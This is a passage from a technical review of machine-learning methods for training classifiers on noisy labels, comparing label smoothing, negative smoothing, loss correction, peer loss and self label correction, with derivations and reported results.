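A limited lead also limits how much a network can lower its loss by memorising a wrong label. If a cat photograph is labelled "fox" and the network gives the ideal smoothed prediction for a cat, 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each other class, its loss on the smoothed "fox" label is 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.1 nats above the minimum. Memorising that label can therefore lower the loss by at most 4.1 nats. With one-hot labels, the possible reduction grows as the network becomes more confident about cats. At a lead of 10, the loss on each cat labelled "fox" is 10 nats. Pereyra and colleagues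 saw a related effect on MNIST, where smoothing and the confidence penalty both produced smaller gradients than dropout. They suggest that the large gradients come from examples where the network is confident in a class other than the label.

Lukasik and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on shrinkage, which means keeping a model's weights small. They rewrite the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty, and prove that for a linear classifier the penalty is smallest when all the weights are zero. They also placed two clusters of points in a plane and flipped 5% of the labels in one cluster, which pulled the dividing line towards that cluster. Smoothing moved the line back towards the ideal position, as did an ordinary penalty on large weights.

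However, shrinkage alone is not enough to improve accuracy. In the simplest example from Lukasik and colleagues, which uses squared error and centred data, smoothing multiplies every weight by 1 − ε, so the highest-scoring class and the accuracy stay the same. The benefit has to come from how shrinkage interacts with cross-entropy, but they leave the formal connection open.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, studied how memorising wrong labels harms a network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. Late in training, the features of all examples with the same label tend to contract to a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. To memorise a photograph of a cat labelled "fox", the network has to move that photograph's features away from those of the other cats and towards those of the foxes. It cannot do this without disturbing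 the features of similar images, so the features of unseen cats also spread out, which Nguyen and colleagues call dilation.

They trained wide nine-layer networks on pairs of classes from four image datasets, redrawing between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. With two classes, half of the redrawn labels are still correct. They measured memorisation by how far the mislabelled images had moved from the true class, and they also measured how widely the test images spread. At least at low to moderate levels, the same amount of memorisation produced the same spread whether the networks were trained with smoothing or with one-hot labels. The smoothed networks memorised less, and they were more accurate on all four datasets apart from a few cases with very little noise.

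Nguyen and colleagues also proved that smoothing leads to less dilation for two classes and low noise. The proof assumes the straight-line relation between memorisation and dilation that the experiments had suggested, and it ignores memorisation of correctly labelled images. They note that other researchers found almost no difference in test accuracy between smoothing and one-hot labels when the labels were clean and the networks were very large, and they suggest that noise and limited capacity are the likely reasons for the disagreement. This explanation fits the 2026 result on forward correction, since both indicate that softening the loss matters most when the network cannot easily fit all the training labels.

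*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that smoothed networks reach neural collapse faster and more completely. Collapse alone doesn't protect against noise, because features can also collapse around wrong labels. As Nguyen and colleagues argued, the spread of the test images' features is a better guide to how well a network handles noise.

In *MaxSup*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise smoothing because it pushes down the labelled class's logit even when the network ranks another class higher, an effect they call error amplification. They show that smoothing equals the ordinary loss plus ε times the amount by which the labelled logit exceeds the average logit, and minimising that extra term lowers the labelled logit. Their method, MaxSup, pushes down the highest logit instead. On ImageNet, a small vision transformer reached 74.2% accuracy without smoothing, 75.9% with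 it and 76.1% with MaxSup.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the label is right, but when it is wrong, the effect they want to remove is useful. For the three-class cat photograph labelled "fox", smoothing with an epsilon of 0.1 reduces the pull on the fox logit from 0.96 to 0.89, whereas MaxSup at the same strength increases it to 0.99 and pushes the cat logit down harder. A method that improves on smoothing with clean labels could therefore do worse than smoothing with noisy ones.

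### How much smoothing is best?

If smoothing works by limiting confidence, its ideal strength should depend on how many labels are wrong. Chen, Ziyin and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of How Label Smoothing Affects Generalization*, derived a rule. They assume that the network fits its smoothed training labels exactly and that a test image behaves like a training image whose label is wrong with probability η. If w is the weight that smoothing leaves on the labelled class, the expected test loss for K classes is

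$$-(1-\eta)\ln w - \eta \ln\frac{1-w}{K-1}$$

The expected loss is lowest at w = 1 − η, where the labelled class's weight equals the share of labels that are correct. With ten classes and 20% noise, the loss is 0.94 nats at this weight and 1.00 at the conventional epsilon of 0.1, where w is 0.91. Without smoothing it is infinite, because the network gives some correct classes zero probability. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, the best weight falls to the probability that two noisy labels of the same image agree. For two classes and 20% noise, that is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

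In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the measured test losses closely matched the formula, but accuracy did not follow it. Under the theory's assumptions, accuracy would always be 1 − η, because a network that has fitted every smoothed label predicts the given class whatever the value of w. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues found that the most accurate networks used much more smoothing than the rule recommends. When at least 15% of the labels were wrong, test error had two low points, one at very strong smoothing and a shallower one at no smoothing. Weak smoothing, with a weight of 0.9 or 0.95 on the labelled class, fell between them and lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points.

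This conflicts with the three-to-four-point gain that Lukasik and colleagues got from weak smoothing. Chen and colleagues used a different dataset and a small network, and trained without weight decay (the usual penalty on large weights), any of which might explain the difference. When they stopped training early, the best amount of smoothing varied so widely that the amount may not have mattered at all, as we would expect if smoothing works mainly by limiting memorisation late in training.

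### What a smoothed network forgets

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, studied smoothing on clean labels and found little effect on accuracy, which rose from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and barely changed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Smoothing had a larger effect on expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which fell from 0.150 to 0.024 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.071 to 0.035 on ImageNet. Training without smoothing and then dividing the network's logits by a well-chosen temperature reduced calibration error about as much.

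With noisy labels, the calibration benefit of label smoothing mostly disappears. On CIFAR-100, Lukasik and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.111 without smoothing, 0.108 at an epsilon of 0.1 and 0.156 at 0.2. Accuracy was still better at 0.2 than without smoothing. Forward and backward correction, which make the network more confident, also worsened calibration.

Müller and colleagues also found that smoothing can make a network a worse teacher for distillation. When they plotted the features of individual images, smoothing had packed each class into a tight cluster at roughly equal distances from the others. An ordinary network might place one poodle image slightly closer to the fish than another, but a smoothed network treats the two nearly alike. This removes the information that makes distillation work, the small differences between wrong classes in the teacher's outputs. On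 MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67% and produced a student with 0.74%. A smoothed teacher had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputes the loss of information. It repeated the plots and observed that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which should make them easier to distinguish.

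Lukasik and colleagues tested whether smoothing a teacher's labels still harms its student when the teacher learns from noisy labels. They trained a teacher on data with 20% noise, then trained a student of the same size on the teacher's predictions alone. On CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher's labels raised the student's accuracy from 64.0% to 64.5% for 32-layer networks and from 64.3% to 65.6% for 56-layer networks. Students did better when the teacher was trained with forward correction, reaching 66.7% and 66.4% respectively.

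Their gains on CIFAR-10 look far larger, from 80.4% to 87.0% and from 78.0% to 87.1%, but the starting figures are doubtful because they match, to two decimal places, the accuracies that the paper reports for networks trained without distillation. If those figures were entered by mistake, some of the gain comes from distillation itself. The CIFAR-100 results are safer evidence and show a modest benefit. Noise plausibly reverses the effect because the differences between individual images that smoothing erases include the ones a teacher uses to memorise wrong labels.

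### Is higher entropy what matters?

If smoothing helps by making predictions less certain, any other method that raises their entropy should help too. Pereyra and colleagues compared smoothing with the confidence penalty on image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. None of these tests added wrong labels, and the networks in the table all used dropout as well. Higher is better for BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human reference translations, and lower is better for the other three measures.

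| Task and measure | Neither | Smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test error (%) | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Next-word prediction, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English-to-German translation, BLEU | 23.4 | 23.5 | 23.4 |
| Speech, phoneme error (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |

The penalty was clearly better for next-word prediction, smoothing was slightly better for speech, and neither helped translation much when dropout was already used. On CIFAR-10, the penalty gave no improvement when training also used standard random changes to the images, such as cropping.

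In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) put the confidence penalty and label smoothing into one family. They used a divergence between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u, with an adjustable setting between 0 and 1. At 0 the divergence is KL(p‖u), the confidence penalty, and at 1 it is KL(u‖p), label smoothing. Settings in between give methods that nobody had tried. The researchers trained many translation models with different settings and strengths, then compared each model's BLEU score with the average entropy of its predictions, as a share of the maximum.

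For German-to-English translation of TED talks, the BLEU score was 35.7 with no regularisation, 36.9 with label smoothing at the standard epsilon of 0.1, and 37.2 with label smoothing at a tuned strength. The tuned confidence penalty and the best intermediate method both scored 37.5. BLEU rose with entropy up to a point and then fell. Entropy was estimated to account for about 25% of the variation in BLEU, and the choice of method for about 5%.

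Entropy therefore matters more than the choice between smoothing and the penalty, but it leaves most of the variation in scores unexplained. The two models that scored 37.5 had entropies of 0.81 and 0.56 of the maximum. Meister and colleagues also found that the choice of method made a detectable difference between models of equal entropy. They recommend the penalty over smoothing because its strength is easier to tune, and because smoothing prevents a model from giving any word zero probability. Neither they nor Pereyra and colleagues tested wrong labels, so their results support the penalty only as a general regulariser. The ProSelfLC experiments did test it with noisy labels.

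The effect of a softer target may depend as much on which classes receive the probability as on how much is spread. *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the uniform distribution used in label smoothing with one learned for each class. In each epoch, the method takes the images whose predicted class matches their label and averages the network's predictions for each class. In the next epoch, it mixes each class's average with the one-hot label of every image labelled as that class. The target for "cat" then gives more probability to "dog" than to "car". The table shows test error, in percent, for a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise.

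| Noise rate | One-hot labels | Uniform smoothing | Class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.8 | 26.4 | 25.2 |
| 20% | 37.8 | 35.5 | 32.7 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 44.0 | 38.9 |
| 60% | 62.1 | 59.5 | 50.0 |
| 80% | 81.6 | 80.4 | 78.2 |

Class averages reduced error by about twice as much as uniform smoothing did at 20% noise, and by nearly five times as much at 60%. They also beat the specialised noisy-label methods in the comparison, except at 80% noise, where a method that used a small set of clean labels did better. Class averaging does not correct labels, so a cat labelled "fox" still gets the target for foxes. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared target, which draws images of the same class together and makes outliers harder to fit. The tests spread label errors evenly over the other classes, which suits the method. When most images wrongly labelled "fox" are cats,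 the average for "fox" can absorb the mistake.

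## When is smoothing harmful, and when do targets sharper than one-hot help?

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *To Smooth or Not?* that label smoothing is harmful once the noise has already spread a network's predictions far enough. In its averaging phase, a network learns the average label of each class. With ten classes and 9% symmetric noise, the average label for cats is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for every other class, which is the same target that an epsilon of 0.1 gives a clean "cat" label. Applying label smoothing to the noisy labels would therefore smooth them a second time. At 40% noise the average is only 0.6 for "cat", and Wei and colleagues propose a negative epsilon to undo the excess smoothing.

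### How much smoothing has the noise already done?

The smoothing formula, (1 − ε)q + εu, can be computed for any ε below 1, including negative values. With three classes and ε = −0.3, a photograph labelled "cat" gets the target [1.2, −0.1, −0.1]. The entries still add up to 1, but the loss becomes 1.2 times the ordinary loss for "cat" minus 0.1 times the loss for each other class. The network can therefore lower its loss by making the other classes less probable. The prediction p is still a probability distribution.

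To find the right epsilon, start with two classes and a noise rate of η for both. The target gives the labelled class a lead of 1 − ε over the other class, and a wrong label reverses that lead. Averaged over the noise, the true class leads by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon) - \eta(1-\varepsilon) = (1-2\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$$

Noise and smoothing each shrink the lead by a factor of their own, and a network that sees only averages cannot tell them apart. Let ε* be the weight that works best on clean labels. To get the same lead from noisy labels, set the product equal to 1 − ε* and solve:

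$$\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon^* - 2\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

This is positive when the noise rate is below ε*/2 and negative when it is above. With K classes, symmetric noise multiplies the true class's lead over each rival by 1 − Kη/(K − 1), and the same steps give

$$\varepsilon = \frac{(K-1)\,\varepsilon^* - K\eta}{(K-1) - K\eta}$$

The formula holds while the true class is still the most common label. If the best weight on clean data is 0.1, the best weight becomes negative above 9% noise. If it is 0 on clean data, the best weight is negative at any nonzero noise level.

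### The prediction and the results

For ten classes and an ε* of 0, the formula gives smoothing rates of −0.29, −0.8 and −2 at noise rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. At 40% noise, the target is 1.72 for the labelled class and −0.08 for each other class. Averaged over the noisy labels, the target for the true class is 0.6 × 1.72 − 0.4 × 0.08 = 1 and the target for every other class is 0, as with clean labels.

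Wei and colleagues trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, using weights from 0.8 down to −6. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the epsilon in brackets where it varies.

| Noise rate | One-hot labels | Best positive weight | Weight nearest the prediction | Weight of −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.1 | 88.9 (0.8) | 87.6 (−0.4) | 88.9 |
| 40% | 80.4 | 82.1 (0.6) | 81.6 (−0.8) | 84.5 |
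| 60% | 75.3 | 74.2 (0.4) | 76.1 (−2) | 77.4 |

As predicted, negative weights gained on positive ones as noise rose and then overtook them, but the best negative weights were larger in magnitude than predicted. The best was −6 at every noise rate, the most extreme weight tested. The predicted weights did little better than one-hot labels at 60% noise and slightly worse than positive smoothing at 40%. Changing ε* does not close the gap, since using −0.4, the best weight on clean labels, gives only about −1.5 at 40% noise and −3.2 at 60%. The formula also implies that positive smoothing should hurt at all three noise rates, but it hurt only at 60%.

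The training recipe may explain why a weight of −6 did best. Training used negative weights only after 120 ordinary epochs, for a further 100 epochs at a learning rate of one millionth, a thousandth of the final rate of ordinary training. A network can hardly change at that rate, and a weight of −6 makes the gradients several times larger, so it may have done best because it changed the network most in the time available. Wei and colleagues report that after the ordinary phase the results were not sensitive to the exact negative value.

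The best weights did match the formula closely on AGNews, a collection of news articles in four classes. At noise rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the formula gives weights of −0.15, −0.36, −0.67 and −1.14. Accuracy with these weights was 88.0%, 87.8%, 87.2% and 86.4%, compared with 87.8%, 86.8%, 85.2% and 82.4% for one-hot labels. Each was the best weight tested, except at 30%, where −0.6 was 0.05 points better. (At 40% it was also the most negative weight tested, so a lower one might have been better.) With one-hot labels, accuracy fell only six points between clean labels and 40% noise, which suggests that the classifier memorised little and so stayed close to the averaging that the formula assumes. However, a wrong estimate of the noise rate can greatly reduce accuracy. When the labels were clean, a weight of −1.14 lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 72.4%.

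The sign of the weight mattered less on labels from human annotators. On Clothing1M, the best positive weight reached 73.4% accuracy and the best negative weight reached 74.2%. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, the accuracies were 82.8% and 83.0%. The gap was large only on CIFAR-100N, where they were 55.8% and 58.6%.

### Where smoothing won

Asymmetric noise is the main exception. Wei and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels in each class to the next class on the list. The best positive smoothing weight reached 90.5% accuracy, the best negative weight 89.7% and one-hot labels 88.3%. At 30% noise, the best negative weight was slightly ahead of the best positive one, at 88.3% to 87.9%.

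The formula does not cover this kind of noise. The average label is 0.8 for the true class and 0.2 for the next one. Negative smoothing subtracts the same amount from every class, so it cannot single out the one that receives the errors. With an epsilon of −6, the average target is 5.0 for the true class, 0.8 for the next class and −0.6 for each of the eight others. The classes that receive no errors are pushed below zero, while the wrong class keeps a positive target that no negative epsilon can bring to zero.

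### A loss with no floor

Negative smoothing fails when training starts with it. With 20% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, a smoothing weight of −0.4 from the first epoch gave 19.7% accuracy, against 89.6% after a warm-up of ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, a weight of −0.8 gave 22.6% without the warm-up and 57.5% with it.

Targets sharper than one-hot can harm training because their loss has no lower bound. With positive smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite lead of the labelled logit over the others, and with one-hot labels it cannot fall below zero. With a target of 1.72 for the labelled class and −0.08 for each of the nine others, the loss keeps falling by 0.72 nats for each unit added to the lead. Early in training, a network can therefore lower its loss by becoming extremely certain about the few patterns it has found, and Wei and colleagues say that it then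 settles into a poor solution.

The same effect appeared on Waveform, a small two-class dataset. With the weight that the formula gives, the average loss on noisy labels was 0.20, 0.22 and 0.19 at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, close to the 0.18 with clean one-hot labels. But at 10% noise, where the formula gives −0.25, a weight of −1.5 lowered the loss to about −61,900. A weight more negative than the formula's makes the wrong class's average target negative, so even a network that cannot memorise anything can lower the loss without limit.

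The warm-up works if the network mostly learns correct patterns in that time, because negative smoothing then makes it more certain of them. Networks usually fit clean labels before wrong ones, but not always. In Liu and Lu's full-batch experiments, networks fitted the wrong labels first, and the gap widened as the noise rate fell. Negative smoothing after a warm-up like that would strengthen the errors.

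### Loss correction and peer loss

Under symmetric noise, backward correction is negative smoothing with the weight the formula gives when ε* is 0. For example, when 20% of labels are redrawn among ten classes, that weight is −0.25.

Wei and colleagues extend the equivalence to forward correction, but only for the minimiser of the expected loss. Forward correction bounds the loss on each example above and below, whereas negative smoothing sets no lower bound. The two can therefore behave very differently in training, as they did in Lukasik and colleagues' experiments.

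Even methods with the same target can differ in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 20%, 40% and 60% symmetric noise, Wei and colleagues got accuracies of 84.8%, 83.4% and 71.5% from backward correction, and 87.3%, 81.7% and 75.8% from negative smoothing with a weight meant to approximate it. They attribute the differences to the warm-up, errors in estimating the noise and training settings. These gaps are as large as most of those between positive and negative smoothing, so a lead of a point or two for either sign is weak evidence that it is better.

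*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) introduced peer loss, which does not require knowing the noise rate. For each training example, it takes the ordinary loss and subtracts the loss for a second image paired with the label of a third. Because that label is unrelated to the second image, the subtracted term is, on average, the cross-entropy between the overall mix of labels and the prediction. When the classes are equally common, that mix is the uniform distribution u, and the effective target is q − u.

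This is what negative smoothing approaches as epsilon goes to minus infinity. Dividing a target by a positive constant changes the scale of the loss but not where its minimum lies, and dividing the smoothed label by 1 − ε gives

$$q + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,u \;\longrightarrow\; q - u$$

The noise rate drops out because symmetric noise only shrinks the average of q − u, multiplying its clean value by 1 − Kη/(K − 1).

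### Rewarding confidence directly

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, multiply the subtracted part of peer loss by a constant β, which turns it into an adjustable reward for confidence. With equally common classes, the target in their method, CORES, is q − βu. A β below 1 matches negative smoothing with an epsilon of −β/(1 − β), and a β of 1 matches peer loss. They suggest a β of 2 for ten classes and 20 for a hundred, which is stronger than any negative smoothing.

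Their theory explains why β must be so large. To cancel the noise, β must be at least the largest ratio, over all possible errors, of the error's probability to the wrong class's share of all labels. With ten equally common classes and 40% symmetric noise, this ratio is 0.044/0.1 = 0.44, which corresponds to an epsilon of −0.8, the value from the formula above. If 20% of each class's labels instead go to a single other class, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so a β of 2 cancels these concentrated errors, which negative smoothing could not. This loss is also unbounded below, so Cheng and colleagues add a tiny constant to each probability inside the logarithm, which limits each term to about 18 nats.

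CORES also uses the network to filter the data. It keeps an example's label if the loss on that label is below the average loss over all K possible labels, and discards it otherwise. A correct label passes whenever the network gives the true class a probability above 1/K. An extended version also trains on the images whose labels it discarded, by teaching the network to give the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. The table shows test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with instance-dependent noise.

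| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.2 | 75.2 | 44.6 |
| Forward correction | 88.1 | 82.7 | 41.6 |
| Peer loss | 89.3 | 81.1 | 73.7 |
| CORES | 89.5 | 82.8 | 79.7 |
| CORES, extended version | 95.4 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

At 60% noise, both methods that reward confidence beat ordinary training and forward correction by about 30 points or more. At 20% noise, they beat ordinary training by only two points, and most of the extended version's advantage came from the discarded images.

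Cheng and colleagues justify rewarding confidence by observing that a model often becomes less confident as it fits label noise, so encouraging confidence counteracts the noise. This holds in the averaging phase but not under full memorisation. The MNIST network of Baygorrea and Gomes became almost certain of the wrong labels it had memorised, and a confidence reward does not discourage that kind of memorisation.

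Wei and colleagues' evidence on confidence has a similar problem. They report that on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, negative smoothing made networks more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones. But they measure confidence as the probability of the true class minus the average probability of the others. This score is lowest when the true class has zero probability, even if the network puts all its probability on one wrong class. Their result therefore does not show that negative smoothing makes a network less certain of its wrong predictions.

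### Expected loss and finite data

The argument for negative smoothing is about the expected loss, averaged over all the labels the noise could have produced, while the argument for positive smoothing is about memorisation of the labels it did produce. Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, identifies the assumption that separates the two arguments. Proofs that loss correction recovers the clean loss assume that, given the true class, the network's prediction does not depend on whether this particular label is wrong. A network that memorises its labels violates this assumption. Liu calls this the memorisation paradox.

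Suppose that a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 for every cat photograph, in a ten-class problem with 40% symmetric noise. With one-hot labels, the photographs labelled "cat" raise the cat logit with strength 0.05, and the mislabelled ones lower it with strength 0.95. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, these give a net downward pull of 0.35, and the pull stays downward until the network's confidence has fallen to 0.6. With a smoothing parameter epsilon of −0.8, the strengths become 0.77 and 1.03, which give a net upward pull of 0.05. The network therefore stays confident that the photographs show cats, as long as its predictions for them change together.

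Now suppose the network has found features that single out one cat labelled "fox". The pull on that photograph's fox logit is 0.99 with a one-hot label and 1.71 with the negative weight. The other photographs don't offset this pull, so the network memorises the error faster with the negative weight. Positive smoothing weakens the pull and makes it reach zero before the network is fully confident in "fox", but it also further lowers the network's confidence in cats.

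In Liu's analysis, whether loss correction or smoothing works better depends on how often an image, or a near-copy of it, appears in the training set. Suppose there are two classes and 20% noise. If an image appears three times and one of its labels is wrong, the true class has 0.67 of the labels. Loss correction raises that to 0.78, while smoothing with an epsilon of 0.1 lowers it to 0.65. If two of the three labels are wrong, the true class has 0.33, which loss correction lowers to 0.22 and smoothing raises to 0.35. Loss correction therefore strengthens the majority label, whether or not it is right. The majority is wrong for 20% of images that appear once, 10% of those that appear three times and about 1% of those that appear eleven times. Correction is therefore likely to help on common kinds of image and less likely to help on rare kinds, for which Liu regards smoothing as the safe option.

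The advantage for rare images is limited, however. In every case above, the top class is the same whether the target is corrected, smoothed or left alone, so the choice changes the probability of the true class but not the network's top prediction for that image. Any gain in accuracy has to come from images that share features. Liu also shows that errors on common images do more damage to generalisation, because the damage grows roughly with the square of how often the image appears, and correction fixes these errors best.

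Negative smoothing weights may also be riskier when data are finite. Wei and colleagues bound how far the loss on a training set can stray from the expected loss. Positive smoothing does not increase this bound, but for negative weights it grows in proportion to 1 − ε, so at ε = −6 it is seven times as large as with one-hot labels.

These results suggest that positive smoothing suits a moderate noise rate and a network that is starting to memorise, as in the experiments of Lukasik and colleagues. Negative smoothing seems to suit heavy, evenly spread noise, plenty of similar examples per class and a network that has already learned the main patterns. Neither stops a large network from fitting every label if it trains for long enough, and the evidence indicates that this is the bigger problem. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, the best runs on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise reached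 83.8% accuracy with positive smoothing and 84.9% with negative smoothing. Early-learning regularisation, which holds the network close to its own earlier predictions, reached 91.3%. At 60% noise the figures were 75.0%, 77.8% and 88.9%.

### Tests since 2025

The newer paper *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* confirms that a correction can be right on average and still fail. Forward correction lost its early gains even when given the exact noise pattern. Toner (2023), in *Label Noise*, had earlier attributed this kind of overfitting to a training loss that falls too low. On fresh labels with 40% symmetric noise in ten classes, no classifier can get its expected loss below 1.55 nats, the entropy of the noise, so a lower training loss suggests memorisation. Toner proposed a floor for the training loss, estimated from the average noise rate alone.

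Tests of ordinary smoothing have given mixed results. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) trained a language model on noisy labels to judge the difficulty of sentences in several languages. It tested epsilons from 0 to 0.2, but no negative values. An epsilon of 0.1 worked best, and predictions got worse from 0.15 upwards. In *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), an epsilon of 0.1 reduced both memorisation and test accuracy in networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

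*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of rewarding confidence. It keeps forward correction and adds a push towards confidence only on examples where the label looks wrong. The method, SPMR, multiplies the network's probability for each class by the chance that the class would have produced the given label. If the class with the highest product differs from the label, training widens that class's lead over its closest rival. With ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, the network must give another class nine times the probability of the labelled class before SPMR treats the label as suspect. At 80% noise, 2.25 times is enough.

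The push is stronger the further the winning class is ahead of the runner-up, so a near-tie produces almost no push. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, forward correction alone reached 68.4% accuracy. Adding a push of constant strength on the doubtful examples raised that to 72.6%, and the graded push reached 75.4%. Training with Toner's floor on the loss reached 71.7% in the same setting. Across five settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the full method gained 2.5 to 7.0 points over forward correction trained for the same 200 epochs. It gained 0.7 to 2.5 points over a stronger version of forward correction, which blends pairs of training images and stops early.

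These figures apply only when the noise pattern is known. When Zhang and colleagues had to estimate it, the share of the push that went to wrong classes rose from 3.2% to between 5.1% and 6.8%, depending on the estimator. They warn that treating the winning class as certain can turn a useful signal into confirmation bias, in which the network reinforces its own mistakes.

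## How can a model correct its own labels, and how far should it trust itself?

Self label correction trains the network on the target (1 − ε)q + εp, which mixes the given label q with the network's own prediction p, so the network risks reinforcing its own mistakes (confirmation bias). Ideally, the trust ε would be 1 when the label is wrong and the prediction is right, and 0 when the label is right and the prediction is wrong. We can't tell from the training data which case applies, so every method needs a proxy for whether the label or the prediction is correct.

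### From unlabelled data to fixed trust

The idea of training a model on its own predictions began with unlabelled data. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) traces it to a 1995 program by Yarowsky that learned to tell apart the senses of a word. The program started from a few labelled sentences, classified the unlabelled ones, drew new rules from the larger set and repeated the cycle. In 2005 Grandvalet and Bengio introduced minimum entropy regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that encourages confident predictions on unlabelled examples. Lee's pseudo-labels (2013) turned the network's predictions on unlabelled examples into training targets. Neither method had to weigh predictions against labels, because these examples had no labels.

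Reed and colleagues applied the idea to examples whose labels might be wrong, and called it bootstrapping. They argue that a wrong label will usually conflict with what the network has learned from similar images, and that this conflict is a reason to override the label. Their clearest example is from person detection, where a photograph shows two people but the annotator marked only one. Ordinary training penalises the network for detecting the other person. To lower its loss, the network must learn to tell the two apart by features unrelated to being a person.

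Bootstrapping was tested in two versions, each of which gave the network's own prediction a fixed weight, epsilon, for all images and throughout training. Soft bootstrapping mixes the predicted probabilities into the given label, and worked best on MNIST with an epsilon of 0.05. Hard bootstrapping mixes in a one-hot vector for the network's top class, and worked best with an epsilon of 0.2. Both started from a network already trained on the given labels. When a share of each digit's labels was changed to one particular other digit, the hard version did much better than ordinary training and the soft version only slightly better. On a dataset of facial expressions, accuracy was 85.3% with ordinary training, 85.6% with soft bootstrapping and 86.8% with hard.

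The weak result for the soft version is easy to explain if the software treats the target as a constant, because an epsilon of 0.05 then only shrinks every gradient by 5%. Reed and colleagues equate soft bootstrapping with minimum entropy regularisation, but the two are equivalent only if the gradient flows through the target.

The gains were larger in person detection, where average precision rose from 30.9% to 44.6% with hard bootstrapping and 43.6% with soft. But an older method that drops the four most confident detections in each image from the loss reached 44.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from no longer penalising the network for confident detections, rather than from correcting the labels.

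Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce "a delusional agent", and they left varying the model's trust in itself over time to future work. *L2B* (2022) shows that the best fixed weight shifts with the noise level, so a value tuned on one dataset may work poorly on another. A fixed weight also cannot be right for both the clean and the mislabelled images in the same dataset.

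Joint optimisation, the staged method that Tanaka and colleagues published in 2018, raises trust in the model's own labels from 0 to 1, but in a single step and for every image at once.

### The ProSelfLC rule

ProSelfLC makes the trust depend on both the stage of training and the individual prediction. Wang and colleagues multiply a global part, g, by a local part, l:

$$\varepsilon = g(t) \times l(p)$$

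$$g(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-B(t/\Gamma - 0.5)}} \qquad l(p) = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln K}$$

Here t is the training step (not the training target), Γ is the total number of steps and B sets how steeply the global part rises. The global part is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that passes through 0.5 halfway through training. With a B of 8, it starts at 0.02, reaches 0.12 a quarter of the way through and 0.88 at three quarters, and ends at 0.98. With a B of 16, the values at one quarter and three quarters are 0.02 and 0.98, so the rise is more abrupt. The local part is the entropy-based confidence measure from the start of this report, so trust is zero for a uniform prediction and equals the global part for a one-hot prediction.

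The loop adds almost no computation, because the network has to produce p anyway:

```
for t = 1 to Γ:
    take a batch of images x with one-hot labels q
    p = softmax(network(x))
    g = 1 / (1 + exp(-B * (t/Γ - 0.5)))
    for each image i in the batch:
        l = 1 - entropy(p[i]) / ln(K)
        epsilon = g * l
        target[i] = (1 - epsilon) * q[i] + epsilon * p[i]
    loss = average over i of cross_entropy(target[i], p[i])
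    update the network's weights to lower the loss
```

Wang and colleagues illustrate the rule with a global part of 0.1 early in training and 0.9 late, and a local part of 0.1 for a hesitant prediction and 0.9 for a confident one. The products are the values of epsilon:

| Stage | Hesitant prediction | Confident, agrees with label | Confident, disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
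| Late | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Early in training, the label dominates the target in every case. This is deliberate, because the network may be confidently wrong at that stage, and the small global part limits the damage. Late in training, a hesitant prediction still leaves the label almost untouched, and a confident prediction that agrees with the label changes only how the target divides the remaining probability. Only a confident prediction that disagrees with the label late in training (the bottom right case) can change the target's top class, because that requires both a disagreement and an epsilon above 0.5.

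For the photograph of a cat labelled "fox", the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, and the local part is 0.80. The target's top class changes from "fox" to "cat" once epsilon passes 0.52, so the global part has to reach 0.66. If the prediction stays the same until then, this happens 58% of the way through training with a B of 8, and 54% with a B of 16.

### How cautious is the rule?

The local part depends on the number of classes, since the same entropy is a smaller fraction of ln K when K is large. Suppose a network gives 0.7 to "cat", 0.3 to the labelled class, "fox", and nothing to the others. At the end of training with B = 8, epsilon is 0.44 for three classes, 0.72 for ten and 0.85 for a hundred. The target's top class stays "fox" with three classes, but changes to "cat" by a small margin with ten and a larger one with a hundred.

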